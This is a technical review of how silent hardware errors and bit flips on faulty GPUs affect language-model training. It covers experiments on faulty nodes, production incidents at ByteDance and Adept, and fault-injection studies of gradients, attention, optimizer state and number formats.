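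A single random bit flip is too mild a model of the whole fault. A defective circuit can corrupt an entire row of a matrix, and may keep doing so until someone removes the GPU. An experiment in which training recovers from one bit flip therefore doesn't show that training would survive a defective GPU.

A better model would draw its errors from observed patterns. Tung and colleagues propose choosing among zeros, NaNs, infinities and ordinary flips at the rates found in their simulation, and placing them at the same regular intervals. Tyagi and colleagues built their model from more than 6,000 simulated error patterns, but they gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones. This seems to conflict with Tung and colleagues' finding that single-bit flips are a minority.

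Random flips are more useful for studying bit-flip attacks. If an experiment flips as many stored weight bits at random as an attacker flips deliberately, any difference in damage comes from the attacker's choice of bits.

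## What happens to a training run on faulty hardware?

One of the first public accounts of silent errors in AI training came from the start-up Adept. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes a run whose loss suddenly became NaN. The team restarted it from the last good checkpoint on the same machines. The loss followed the same curve as before, but the NaN came at a different step. This suggested faulty hardware but didn't prove it, because two runs on healthy chips can also differ slightly. The team then made the training deterministic, so that healthy hardware would repeat every number exactly. After that, the numbers matched from run to run until a NaN appeared, at a different step each time.

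A later run produced no NaN, but at some point its loss differed slightly from that of every earlier run, and training continued. The team noticed only because it had those runs for comparison. The ECC counters showed nothing unusual. After the team found and replaced one faulty machine, the job ran for weeks without a NaN.

Elsen and colleagues ask whether the same thing had happened in their earlier runs and how it had affected those runs. The best evidence on the effects comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained models on machines they knew to be faulty.

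### Training on 15 faulty machines

Ma and colleagues used 15 machines, or nodes, that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both at once, with the same data and settings. Each node split the work of every layer across several AI chips.

This comparison works only if two healthy nodes agree exactly. They normally don't, because computers round after every addition, which makes the sum depend on the order of the additions. The researchers used a compiler that fixes the order of all instructions, and confirmed that their healthy nodes then gave the same results bit for bit. Any difference within a pair therefore had to come from the faulty node.

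There was another difficulty. One wrong number early in a training step changes everything that the node computes from it, even if the rest of the arithmetic is correct. Ma and colleagues therefore studied the errors at three levels. At the first two, they overwrote the faulty node's results with correct ones, to separate new errors from the effects of old ones:

- For single blocks of computation, they compared the two nodes' outputs after every attention block (which relates the words in a text to one another) and every feed-forward block (which then processes each position separately). They did this in both the forward and the backward pass. The faulty node then received the correct output, so it started the next block with the right inputs.
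- For whole training steps, they let errors build up through the forward and backward passes and compared the gradients at the end. They then replaced the faulty node's weights with the healthy node's, so that both began the next step from the same place.
- For longer training, they overwrote nothing and let the errors accumulate.

The healthy node made all the comparisons because a faulty chip might get those wrong too. The method assumes that the nodes exchanged data without errors, but all of them had passed communication tests.

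#### Errors in single blocks

At the first level, 12 of the 15 nodes made errors while training a 16-layer model on Wikipedia text, at widely varying rates. On Node 11, the worst, about 3% of the numbers output by the forward attention blocks were wrong. Node 15 had errors only in backward feed-forward blocks, at an average rate of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The error rates for its individual layers are all multiples of one smallest value, which presumably represents a single wrong number. If so, five of nearly 700 trillion numbers were wrong on Node 15.

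The errors came in bursts. Node 7, for example, usually made none but had occasional spikes. On Nodes 10 and 11, the error rate peaked in the first few steps. Ma and colleagues think this may be because starting a run puts more load on the system.

In the worst case, on Node 9, the wrong numbers were off by an average of almost 10¹³ times the correct value. This is a relative error, and relative errors become huge when the correct value is close to zero. A number that should be 10⁻¹⁵ and comes out as 0.01 is off by a factor of 10¹³ and may still be harmless.

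These error rates are probably underestimates, because comparing and overwriting results after every block left the chips idle more often, and they made fewer errors when they were less busy. Node 14 rarely made errors at this level, but at the next level, where results were overwritten less often, its gradients were wrong at every step.

#### Errors in the gradient

For the second level, the researchers trained a model with about 8 billion weights and measured how far the faulty node's gradient $g'$ was from the correct gradient $g$. Their measure is the size of the difference relative to the size of the correct gradient, at the worst step of the run:

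$$\max_{\text{steps}} \frac{\lVert g' - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The highest value was 5.1%, on Node 11, and the value was below 1% on eight of the 15 nodes. An error of 5.1% can turn the gradient by at most about 3 degrees, so the weights would still move in almost exactly the right direction.

The norm covers all 8 billion entries together, though, so a large error in a few of them could go unnoticed. If the whole 5.1% were in the gradient of one weight, that entry would be off by more than 4,000 times the size of a typical entry. Tiny errors in every entry could produce the same norm but might affect training quite differently.

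#### Errors over a longer run

With no overwriting, the loss during pre-training was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy nodes, but the weights moved steadily apart. Node 13's weights matched the healthy node's exactly until about step 450, when the first error presumably occurred, and then quickly diverged.

The weights drifted at similar rates on most nodes, even though some nodes made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only start the drift. Once two copies of a model differ slightly, they compute slightly different gradients, and ordinary training moves them further apart.

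Ma and colleagues also conclude that the models were heading for different optima, which are different sets of weights that work about equally well. The pre-training runs were too short to establish this. They lasted 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000, and the first 2,000 were a warm-up, in which the size of the weight updates gradually increases. The similar losses are therefore evidence about the beginning of training, but weak evidence about the months that follow in a large run. None of these runs had a loss spike, though production runs do, and Ma and colleagues suggest that their runs may have been too short or their model too small.

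### Fine-tuning on the faulty machines

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They did one run for each question set on each of 15 faulty nodes, for a total of 90 runs. The runs ended in three different ways.

In 28 of the runs, the model gave exactly the same answers as the one from the healthy node. Nodes 2 and 12 matched the healthy node on all six tasks. Most of these runs probably had no errors, so they aren't evidence that training can tolerate errors.

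In another 60 runs, some of the answers changed but the accuracy stayed about the same. The largest drop was 2.8 percentage points, and the largest gain was 4.1. For comparison, fine-tuning on a healthy node with the training examples in a different order moved the accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

The paper reports that silent errors changed no more answers than reshuffling the training data did. That holds for five of the six tasks, if we leave out two failed runs on Node 6. On the sixth, ScienceQA, reshuffling changed 14.6% of the answers, while six faulty nodes each changed more, up to 21.5%. It's hard to know how much this difference matters, because the baseline is only one reshuffled run per task.

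The last two runs, both on Node 6, ended with 0% accuracy. One was on CosmosQA, a reading test on which the model scored 56% before fine-tuning and 91% after fine-tuning on the healthy node. Random guessing would get some questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. Its loss had spiked near the end of training. Loss also spiked on other nodes during this task, but in the middle of the run, when there was still time to recover.

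Node 6 would have been hard to pick out in advance. The table compares it with five other nodes and, for each node, uses the kind of block with the highest error rate.

| Node | Wrong numbers in the worst kind of block | Worst gradient error | Results on the six fine-tuning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | normal accuracy |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | normal accuracy |
| 1 | 1 in 6,400 | 3.7% | normal accuracy |
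| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 0% on two tasks, normal on four |
| 15 | 1 in 135 trillion | 0.04% | normal accuracy |
| 2 | none found | 0.2% | same answers as the healthy node |

Node 11 made millions of times as many errors as Node 6 and caused no obvious harm. The error rates were measured during pre-training, and Node 6 may have behaved differently during fine-tuning. Even so, the number of errors was clearly a poor predictor of the damage. An error's location, size and timing may all matter more. An attacker would choose all three, so normal accuracy on Node 11 is weak evidence that a model could withstand a few well-chosen errors.

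The experiment differs from a large production run in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The whole model was on the faulty node, with no healthy replicas to dilute its errors. Each fine-tuning run also happened only once per node, so the number of total failures, two in 90 runs, could easily have been none or five.

### How one chip's error reaches every replica

In a large run, the effect of an error depends on where in the training step it occurs. Elsen and colleagues distinguish errors in a machine's own gradient from errors in its weight update.

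An error in one replica's gradient goes into the average of all the replicas' gradients. Averaging over 1,000 replicas would nearly eliminate errors like those on Ma and colleagues' 15 nodes, but whatever remains ends up in every replica's weights and optimizer state. The replicas still agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Elsen and colleagues say the only way to detect such an error during training is to do extra work, such as repeating the computation.

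An error in the weight update happens after the machines' gradients have been averaged. If each machine updates its own full copy of the model, the error affects only the faulty machine's copy, and comparing it with the others will reveal the error. After the error, the faulty machine computes its gradients from the wrong weights, and those gradients go into the average at every later step. In some large runs, each machine stores only part of the weights to save memory. There is then no second copy to compare with, and the other machines use the wrong weights directly.

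Adept also saw a stranger pattern, in which a third of the machines held one version of the training state and two thirds held another. So many machines could not plausibly have made the same mistake independently. Instead, the error spread when the machines shared the averaged gradient. They form a ring, and each adds up one portion of the gradient and passes the result to its neighbour, which copies it and passes it on. If a number changes on the way, every machine further along the ring receives the wrong value, while the machines before that point have the right one.

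Silent errors in communication between GPUs may be rare. Lei and colleagues saw none at ByteDance, where all the silent errors they could reproduce came from computation or memory. They suggest this is because GPU communication has several layers of error checking.

#### Errors in checkpoints

The effects of a faulty GPU's errors remain in the checkpoints after the GPU is replaced. A run that restarts from a contaminated checkpoint continues from the wrong weights, even on healthy hardware.

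It is hard to know which checkpoints are contaminated. On Node 13, a checkpoint from step 400 would have been clean and one from step 500 would have been contaminated, but the loss matched the healthy node's throughout. Adept went back far enough to feel certain that the checkpoint was clean, which may mean discarding a lot of good training.

Judging by the fine-tuning results, many contaminated checkpoints would still lead to a model that is just as accurate, only with different weights. But engineers who find a faulty GPU halfway through a run can't easily tell whether their checkpoint is one of those.

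### Failures in production

Averaging gradients across replicas does not always protect a large run from a hardware fault. Lei and colleagues report an incident in a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs in which the loss spiked by only a few per cent but the gradient norm spiked by far more. Unless the error happened after the averaging, the faulty replica's gradient must have been wrong by many times its normal size.

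Software bugs and unstable training can also cause a loss spike like this. Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance's engineers came to suspect the hardware in one such case. They started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The first two runs had similar spikes, which suggested a repeatable problem in the software or data. The third and fourth had none, and four of the remaining six spiked at completely different steps from the first two. The engineers stopped the training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one of the GPUs was defective.

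The four clean runs suggest that the checkpoint was sound, because all ten runs started from it. They also show that a single rerun could have been misleading, since an engineer who got a clean run might have dismissed the spike as bad luck.

Other errors crash the program. Besides the mismatched array sizes, Zheng and colleagues describe a crash in the step that turns pieces of text into numbers. The program looks up each piece in a table by its row number, and first takes a remainder to keep that number within the table. A GPU got the remainder wrong, and the program crashed when it tried to read a row that didn't exist. The line of code that crashed was again correct. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they considered the hardware.

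Crashes are expensive, but they protect the model by stopping the program before the error can reach the weights, although the same GPU may have made other errors earlier. Row numbers and array sizes are whole numbers with a narrow valid range, so a wrong one is likely to cause a crash. A wrong weight or activation is usually still a valid number, so training continues. This may partly explain why only 3 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected at ByteDance had caused a visible failure.

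### Why the loss can look normal

The loss at each step is an average over many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Each step in Ma and colleagues' pre-training runs covered about a million tokens, so an error that spoiled the prediction for one token would barely change the loss. Training also partly corrects small errors, because the next gradient is computed from the weights the error has shifted and still points towards a lower loss.

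The loss varies slightly between runs even on healthy hardware, so small errors can go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues found that changing only the layout of the network between the GPUs changed the loss, because it changed the order of the additions. Repeating a 64-GPU run on 128 GPUs changed the loss more than adding a faulty GPU did.

Researchers tested how much corruption can occur without noticeably changing the loss. During training, they changed a randomly chosen 10% of the values in the model's tensors, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another, and compared the results with an unmodified run over about 6,000 steps. The loss initially differed from that of the unmodified run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

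The errors in this simulation affected more values than even Node 11 did, but each error was modest. Real hardware faults tend to affect far fewer values and can change them by factors of hundreds or more. The test is good evidence that many small errors can occur without showing up in the loss. It doesn't show what happens when one number becomes enormous, which is the case that matters most for an attacker flipping an exponent bit.

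The loss also changes late, if it visibly changes at all. When Zheng and colleagues recorded all the tensors on defective GPUs, the first wrong values appeared well before the loss changed. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Node 10 kept making errors, but its loss looked the same as the healthy node's in both pre-training and fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned models on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the loss curves from all 15 faulty nodes were identical to the healthy node's, but ten of the finished models disagreed with the healthy node's model on 14% to 17% of the test questions.

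### What a faulty GPU costs

Zheng and colleagues use the records of ByteDance's on-call engineers to estimate how much computing a defective GPU wastes. In their table, the error rate is how often the fault visibly changes the loss, and the wasted computing is given as a share of what one full training run needs.

| Error rate | Expected steps until the error shows | Contaminated checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging |
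|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 10 | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 100 | about 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.51% | 290% |

Debugging is by far the larger cost. To find the fault, engineers rerun the training until the error recurs, so an error that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much computing to trace.

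The retraining column is harder to explain. Its first three figures fit a fixed overhead of 0.01% plus 0.001% for each step before the error shows. On that pattern, the last row should be about 10%, but it repeats the 1.51% from the row above. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the repetition, but they call the retraining figures optimistic and say the real overhead was much higher.

For the rarest errors in the table, finding the faulty GPU this way would take nearly three times as much computing as the training run, so retraining the whole model on different machines would take less.

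## Which errors do lasting damage to training?

Node 11 made millions of times as many errors as Node 6, but only Node 6 ruined any models. It's hard to learn why from faulty machines, because nobody controls where or when they go wrong. In fault injection, researchers instead put errors into training on healthy hardware, choosing the place, size and timing, and compare the result with an undisturbed run.

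He (2023), in *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, ran more than 2.9 million of these experiments, mostly with image-recognition networks. In each one, He flipped a single bit inside a modelled AI chip for one clock cycle, calculated which numbers would come out wrong, and continued training with them. Depending on the network, 82% to 90% of the faults made no significant difference to the final accuracy. The rest caused infinities, NaNs or a drop in accuracy. In a pattern He calls SlowDegrade, one flipped bit in the backward pass made accuracy fall over the next 10 to 100 steps and then stay low. This happened only with optimizers that keep running averages of past gradients, such as Adam. The same pattern later appeared in data centres training large models.

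Later studies examined language models. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, injected one-off errors into the forward pass, the gradients and the optimizer state. According to Tyagi and colleagues, that work involved more than 300,000 runs and 5,000 hours of computing, or about a minute per run. A minute is long enough to detect a crash or a sudden spike in the loss, but probably too short to determine whether the damage lasts.

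Three studies from 2026 followed the damage for longer. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU, for up to 10,000 steps. Tyagi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights from start to finish on 16 GPUs and simulated faults on one of them. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues compared errors in different parts of a model, first in models with about 130 million weights and then in models with up to 1 billion.

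### What flipping an exponent bit does

The size of a bfloat16 number is proportional to $2^{\,e-127}$, and its eight exponent bits, $e_7$ down to $e_0$, spell out $e$:

$$e = \sum_{j=0}^{7} 2^j e_j.$$

Flipping bit $j$ from 0 to 1 adds $2^j$ to $e$ and leaves the rest alone, so the number grows by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{\,e+2^j-127}}{2^{\,e-127}} = 2^{2^j}.$$

If a value is a normal floating-point number before and after the flip, flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by a fixed factor, and flipping the same bit from 1 to 0 divides it by that factor. The factor is only 2 for the lowest exponent bit, but each higher bit's factor is the square of the one before.

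Altenbernd and colleagues tested the bits one at a time in their 60-million-weight model. They flipped a bit in the inputs to the GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions, in about one training step out of ten, for 1,000 steps. Flips in the sign and the fraction made no measurable difference to the final loss. The results for the exponent bits follow the size of the factor:

| Exponent bit | Factor | Effect on the 60-million-weight model |
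|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 2, 4, 16 | none measurable |
| 3, 4 | 256, 65,536 | higher final loss |
| 5, 6, 7 | 4 × 10⁹, 2 × 10¹⁹, 3 × 10³⁸ | NaN |

#### Why small gradients are more exposed

A flip makes a number larger only if the bit was 0 to begin with. Here are the four highest exponent bits for numbers of different sizes:

| Size of the number | Bits 7, 6, 5, 4 | High bits whose flip enlarges it |
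|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 | 0 1 1 1 | 7 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 1 1 0 | 7 and 4 |
| 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 1 0 1 | 7 and 5 |
| 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 1 0 0 | 7, 5 and 4 |

Most activations and weights belong in the first row, where only one of the four bits is dangerous. Gradients are often much smaller. Flipping bit 4 turns a gradient of 10⁻⁶ into about 0.07, whereas the same flip would shrink an activation of 0.5 to almost nothing. A gradient that grows can dominate the update, while one that shrinks to zero only drops out of it.

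Xia and colleagues tested this by multiplying the loss by $2^k$ before the backward pass, which makes every gradient $2^k$ times larger, and dividing the gradients by $2^k$ before the update. On healthy hardware the update stays the same, but the gradients have different exponent bits during the backward pass. The team tried nine values of $k$ and compared the risk predicted by the exponent rule with the damage to the final loss. The rank correlation was 0.87 in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 0.65 in one with 1 billion, though the second result could more easily be chance (p = 0.067). The best value was $k = 15$, which moves a gradient of 10⁻⁶ up to 0.03, into the first row of the table. Scaling doesn't help with bit 7, which is 0 in every number below 2.

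#### Number formats

The exponent rule also helps to explain a difference that Tyagi and colleagues found between number formats. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, so a single flip changes a number by a factor of at most 65,536. In bfloat16 the factor can be $2^{128}$. With the smaller GPT-2 model, 17% of the FP16 runs crashed and 11% finished with a noticeably different quality, compared with 27% and 6% for bfloat16. The difference makes sense if an error in FP16 more often leaves a number that is large but still usable. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the bfloat16 crashes to a narrower range, but bfloat16 has a far wider range than FP16.

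They also rank FP8, an 8-bit format, as the most resilient because the final quality of its runs varied least. But that ranking leaves out crashes, and 42% of the FP8 runs crashed, a higher share than in either of the other formats.

### Forward pass or backward pass?

Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors separately into each of the model's 15 types of matrix multiplication, five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. The gradient norm, normally about 2, stayed near that level after forward-pass errors, but backward-pass errors sometimes raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. The final loss rose almost only in runs with backward-pass errors.

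At each layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's weights and another for its inputs, and passes the second to the previous layer. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in weight gradients did little harm, while errors in input gradients and in the outputs of the forward pass did much more. They attribute the small effect of weight-gradient errors to momentum, which smooths them out, and to averaging, which shrinks them to a sixteenth of their size.

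The averaging argument is weak, because an error in the forward pass or in an input gradient reaches the weights through the same average. A better explanation may be how far the error spreads. A wrong weight gradient affects one layer's weights, while a wrong input gradient affects the gradients of every earlier layer.

The two studies disagree about the forward pass, which may be partly because they count crashes differently. In the runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit often produced NaNs in the forward pass too, but a comparison of final losses doesn't reflect this. Tyagi and colleagues count crashes as an outcome, and forward errors caused many of those crashes. They also injected whole patches of wrong values, which disrupts a model more than one wrong bit in a single GPU thread.

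### Queries, keys and values

Xia and colleagues found that, among errors in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys had the smallest immediate effect on the loss but could have the largest lasting effect. Queries and keys are two of the three sets of numbers that an attention block computes.

For each token, the block computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $u$. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key what it offers to other tokens, and the value the information it passes on. To process one token, the block compares its query with the key of every token $i$ up to that point, converts the scores $s_i$ into weights $a_i$, and uses these to average the values:

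$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i u_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The middle step is the softmax, and it makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

#### The experiment

Xia and colleagues used two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. In each run they chose one output of one layer, such as the keys, and corrupted it in 1% of the training steps. Each time, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 randomly chosen numbers. They then measured how far the loss rose above that of a healthy run, at the worst point and at the final step. To allow for ordinary variation, they divided both figures by the largest difference between healthy runs.

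Errors in the values and the feed-forward block caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Errors in the normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers before each block, also had a lasting effect. This is to be expected, because the model computes the queries and keys from the output of one of these steps.

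The pattern held for SmolLM2 when the team used a different layer, corrupted 1% of each tensor instead of a fixed 100,000 numbers, or corrupted only 0.1% of the steps, which is roughly one step in a run of about 800.

#### Why the loss barely moves

The softmax limits the effect of an error in a query or key. However large the error, the weights $a_i$ still add up to 1, so the output $o$ is still an average of correct values, but with the wrong weights. Altenbernd and colleagues likewise saw errors raise some attention scores to 3 × 10²⁰ with little effect on the final loss. The effect of an error in a value has no such limit, because the value goes straight into the average.

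The residual connection that follows reduces the effect further. It adds the block's output $o$ to its input $x$, so the model passes on $x + o$. If $o$ is wrong but of normal size, the correct $x$ still makes up much of the sum. But if $o$ contains a value of 10³⁰, $x$ is lost. The loss then jumps, and the unusual size of the numbers makes the error easy to spot.

#### Why the damage might last

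According to Xia and colleagues, value errors fade because normalisation brings the numbers back to their usual scale and healthy updates follow. They argue that errors in queries and keys last longer because the changed attention affects later weight updates. But the injected error is gone after one step, so any later effect must come through the gradients it leaves behind.

The mathematics of the backward pass suggests how this could happen. When normalisation divides a huge vector by its size, it also divides the gradient that flows back through it. A token with a wildly wrong value therefore contributes little to most of the weight gradients. After a query error, the vectors have their normal size and the gradient flows back at full strength. The gradient for each key is

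$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \cdot \frac{q}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, so a query that is 1,000 times too large can also make this gradient 1,000 times too large. (The exception is when the softmax puts all its weight on a single token. The first factor is then zero.) This is a conjecture, because Xia and colleagues traced the errors only through the forward pass.

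#### How much damage it is

The lasting effect may be small in absolute terms. Healthy SmolLM2 runs differed in loss by at most 0.00046 at the final step, so an error that left a difference ten times as large would raise the loss by only about 0.005. Altenbernd and colleagues would not have noticed that increase, because the loss in their healthy runs varied by 0.006. This may be why they found errors in the forward pass mostly harmless and Xia and colleagues did not.

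Another experiment by Xia and colleagues also suggests that gradients matter more than queries and keys. They injected errors into both passes of two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and tried protecting one part at a time. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a healthy run when each injection corrupted ten numbers:

| Protection | Llama, 1 billion weights | Qwen, 0.6 billion weights |
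|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | 0.0230 |
| Queries and keys only | 0.0169 | 0.0215 |
| Gradients only, through scaling by $2^{15}$ | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

Protecting the gradients removed at least 95% of the damage, while protecting the queries and keys removed less than 7%. When each injection introduced 100,000 wrong numbers, unprotected training broke down, and scaling the gradients alone was no longer enough.

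### How long the optimizer remembers a bad gradient

A wrong gradient exists for only one step, but Adam adds it to the running averages $m$ and $v$. Suppose the gradient for one weight normally has size $\gamma$ and an error makes it $K$ times larger, where $K$ is huge. Just after the error,

$$m \approx (1-\beta_1)K\gamma, \qquad v \approx (1-\beta_2)K^2\gamma^2, \qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} \approx \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}.$$

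$K$ cancels out, so the size of the step doesn't depend on the size of the error. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate $\eta$. It keeps moving the wrong way while $m$ decays and ends up about $32\eta$ from where it should be.

The longer-lasting problem is that $v$ stays too large and holds back later updates. The error's share of $v$ falls back to the normal size of $v$, about $\gamma^2$, after roughly

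$$n \approx \frac{\ln\left((1-\beta_2)K^2\right)}{1-\beta_2}$$

steps. For an error of $K = 1{,}000$ this is about 6,900 steps, and for $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ about 21,000. The setting of $\beta_2$ makes a big difference. With the 0.95 that Xia and colleagues used for their larger models, the same two errors fade in about 210 and 480 steps.

Results from real faulty hardware are consistent with this. On 12 machines with silent faults, the worst final loss was 0.2% higher than on a healthy machine when $\beta_2$ was 0.95, and 3.1% higher when it was 0.999. The higher setting also made training less stable on the healthy machine, so the longer memory may not be the only cause of the larger increase.

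Recovery could take millions of steps in an extreme case, where $\beta_2$ is 0.9999, a value some data centres use, and the faulty running average is around 10¹⁹. Most of the networks that lost accuracy because of a bad gradient history still had low accuracy after twice the normal training time.

#### Gradient clipping

Most large training runs use gradient clipping, which limits the damage. If the norm of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, often 1, the program scales the gradient down to that threshold. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated one experiment without clipping, and a single corrupted gradient made $v$ infinite. The updates then shrank to zero, so training stopped progressing. With clipping, the same faults caused repeated loss spikes, but training continued.

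But when one entry is enormous, clipping also shrinks all the correct entries to almost nothing. If the norm is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the optimizer updates the weights from momentum alone. In a data-parallel run, one faulty replica can therefore waste a step's work on thousands of GPUs. The norm can be infinite even when every entry is finite, because computing it involves squaring the entries, and the square of anything above about 2 × 10¹⁹ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. An error large enough to make the norm infinite may do less lasting harm than one just below that limit, because a gradient of zero adds nothing to $v$.

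Capping each entry separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. On the same 12 faulty machines, at ten times the usual learning rate, a fixed cap tight enough to stop training from diverging also raised the healthy machine's loss by 2%. A cap that adapted to each entry's history raised that loss by less. But no cap prevented the NaNs that one of the machines produced when it trained a larger model.

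#### One bad step or several

A single bad step often does no measurable damage. Altenbernd and colleagues started a fault at step 500 and compared the models' loss at step 1,000. It was 4.30 both in healthy runs and after one faulty step, but 4.35 after nine consecutive faulty steps.

Repeated faults did much more damage. In runs of 10,000 steps, the team injected a fault into the two most sensitive backward operations about once every 100 steps, and each fault lasted one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. This was like losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training, or 30 to 40 per fault.

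#### Errors in the weights

An error in a master weight can last longest, because only further training can correct it. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, so an error of size $\delta$ takes at least about $\delta/\eta$ steps to undo. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, as in the larger models of Xia and colleagues, an error of 0.5 would take at least about 10,000 steps to undo, and a weight that a bit flip had raised to 10³⁸ would never recover.

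| Where the error starts | How long the wrong number lasts | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | less than one step | wrong gradients in that step |
| Gradient | less than one step | dozens of steps in $m$, hundreds or thousands in $v$ |
| Optimizer average $v$ | hundreds or thousands of steps | updates that are too small |
| Master weight | until training moves it back, if it can | wrong activations and gradients at every step |

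### Faults that keep coming back

The optimizer has time to recover from a one-off error, but it may not when a permanently defective GPU keeps causing errors. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent faults in 7,664 training runs, varying the share of steps in which the fault caused an error. They measured quality by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss (lower is better). In 57% to 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, the final perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.5.

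Errors in up to one step in 100 made no detectable difference to perplexity, but damage appeared when errors affected about one step in 20. In the worst case, with an error at every step, the typical FP16 run still ended with a perplexity of 28.6, but one run in 20 ended above 192. Faults that began early in training did more harm than those that began later.

The failed runs went wrong in three ways. Some had so many NaNs that the software skipped most of the updates, and the loss climbed. Others never produced a NaN but ended with a worse loss. In a third group, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted from those of the healthy run. Tyagi and colleagues gave the larger GPT-2 model two language-comprehension tests, and versions from this third group scored lower than healthy ones despite their normal perplexity. Healthy runs can also differ on such tests, so a small gap would be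 weak evidence of damage.

A permanent fault can also do damage that shows only after someone replaces the chip. Deutsch and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on simulated hardware in which one bit of some weights was stuck at 0. Accuracy looked normal during training, but when they tested the model without the fault, its accuracy got worse the longer it had trained. They suspect the model had adapted to the fault.

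The exponent rule suggests how this could happen. The stuck bit was bit 28, which is exponent bit 5 in an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. That bit is 1 in most weights, and holding it at 0 divides those weights by about 4 billion. If AlexNet used this format, the fault effectively removed some of its connections, and the network learned to work without them. Running the network on healthy hardware would have restored those connections, with weights that training had never properly tested.

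### How realistic are the injected errors?

The experiments differ greatly in dose, meaning how many numbers they corrupt and how often:

| Study | Errors in a faulty step | Share of steps with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues, long runs | one selected bit in matrix multiplications | about 3% |
| Tyagi and colleagues | patterns from a simulated GPU | 0.1% to 100% |
| Xia and colleagues, small models | 100,000 numbers, four bits each | 1% (0.1% in one variant) |

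The error count in the last row is high but plausible. In Llama 3.2-1B, a layer's output for a 1,024-token text has about 2 million numbers, so 100,000 errors would affect about 5% of them. Node 11 got about 3% of its numbers wrong in its worst kind of block, but it was the worst of the 15 nodes. Node 6 got only one number in 580 million wrong.

The size of the errors is less realistic. Flipping four random bits of a bfloat16 number hits at least one exponent bit 96% of the time and the top exponent bit, the most dangerous one, 25% of the time. But in the circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues, exponent bits flipped least often. The worst gradient on Node 11 was off by 5%, whereas the most harmful injections by Altenbernd and colleagues raised the gradient norm at least fiftyfold. The jump in gradient norm at ByteDance suggests that errors that large may still occur in production.

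Real errors are also usually much rarer than those Altenbernd and colleagues tested. Their smallest model took about a second per step, so a fault every 100 steps meant one about every 100 seconds. The median defective chip that Mitra and colleagues measured at Google gave one wrong output per 1,100 hours, about 40,000 times less often. Altenbernd and colleagues call their rates stress tests. They also used earlier experiments to pick the most sensitive operations and bits, somewhat as an attacker would. This selection may explain why they measured damage from errors in one step out of 100, while Tyagi and colleagues found none at that rate.

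High doses of errors help show which parts of a model are sensitive, because the effects stand out from ordinary variation, but they are much less useful for predicting how one defective GPU will affect a particular run.

#### From small models to large ones

None of the models in the three 2026 studies had more than 1.3 billion weights, and all the runs were short by commercial standards. Xia and colleagues trained their larger models on about 100 million tokens, while commercial models train on trillions. Their reported changes in loss and perplexity imply a perplexity of about 230 even in healthy runs, so these models were still very early in training. They measured the "final" loss at step 2,035, at most about 800 steps after the first error. An effect still present at that point could disappear over months of further training.

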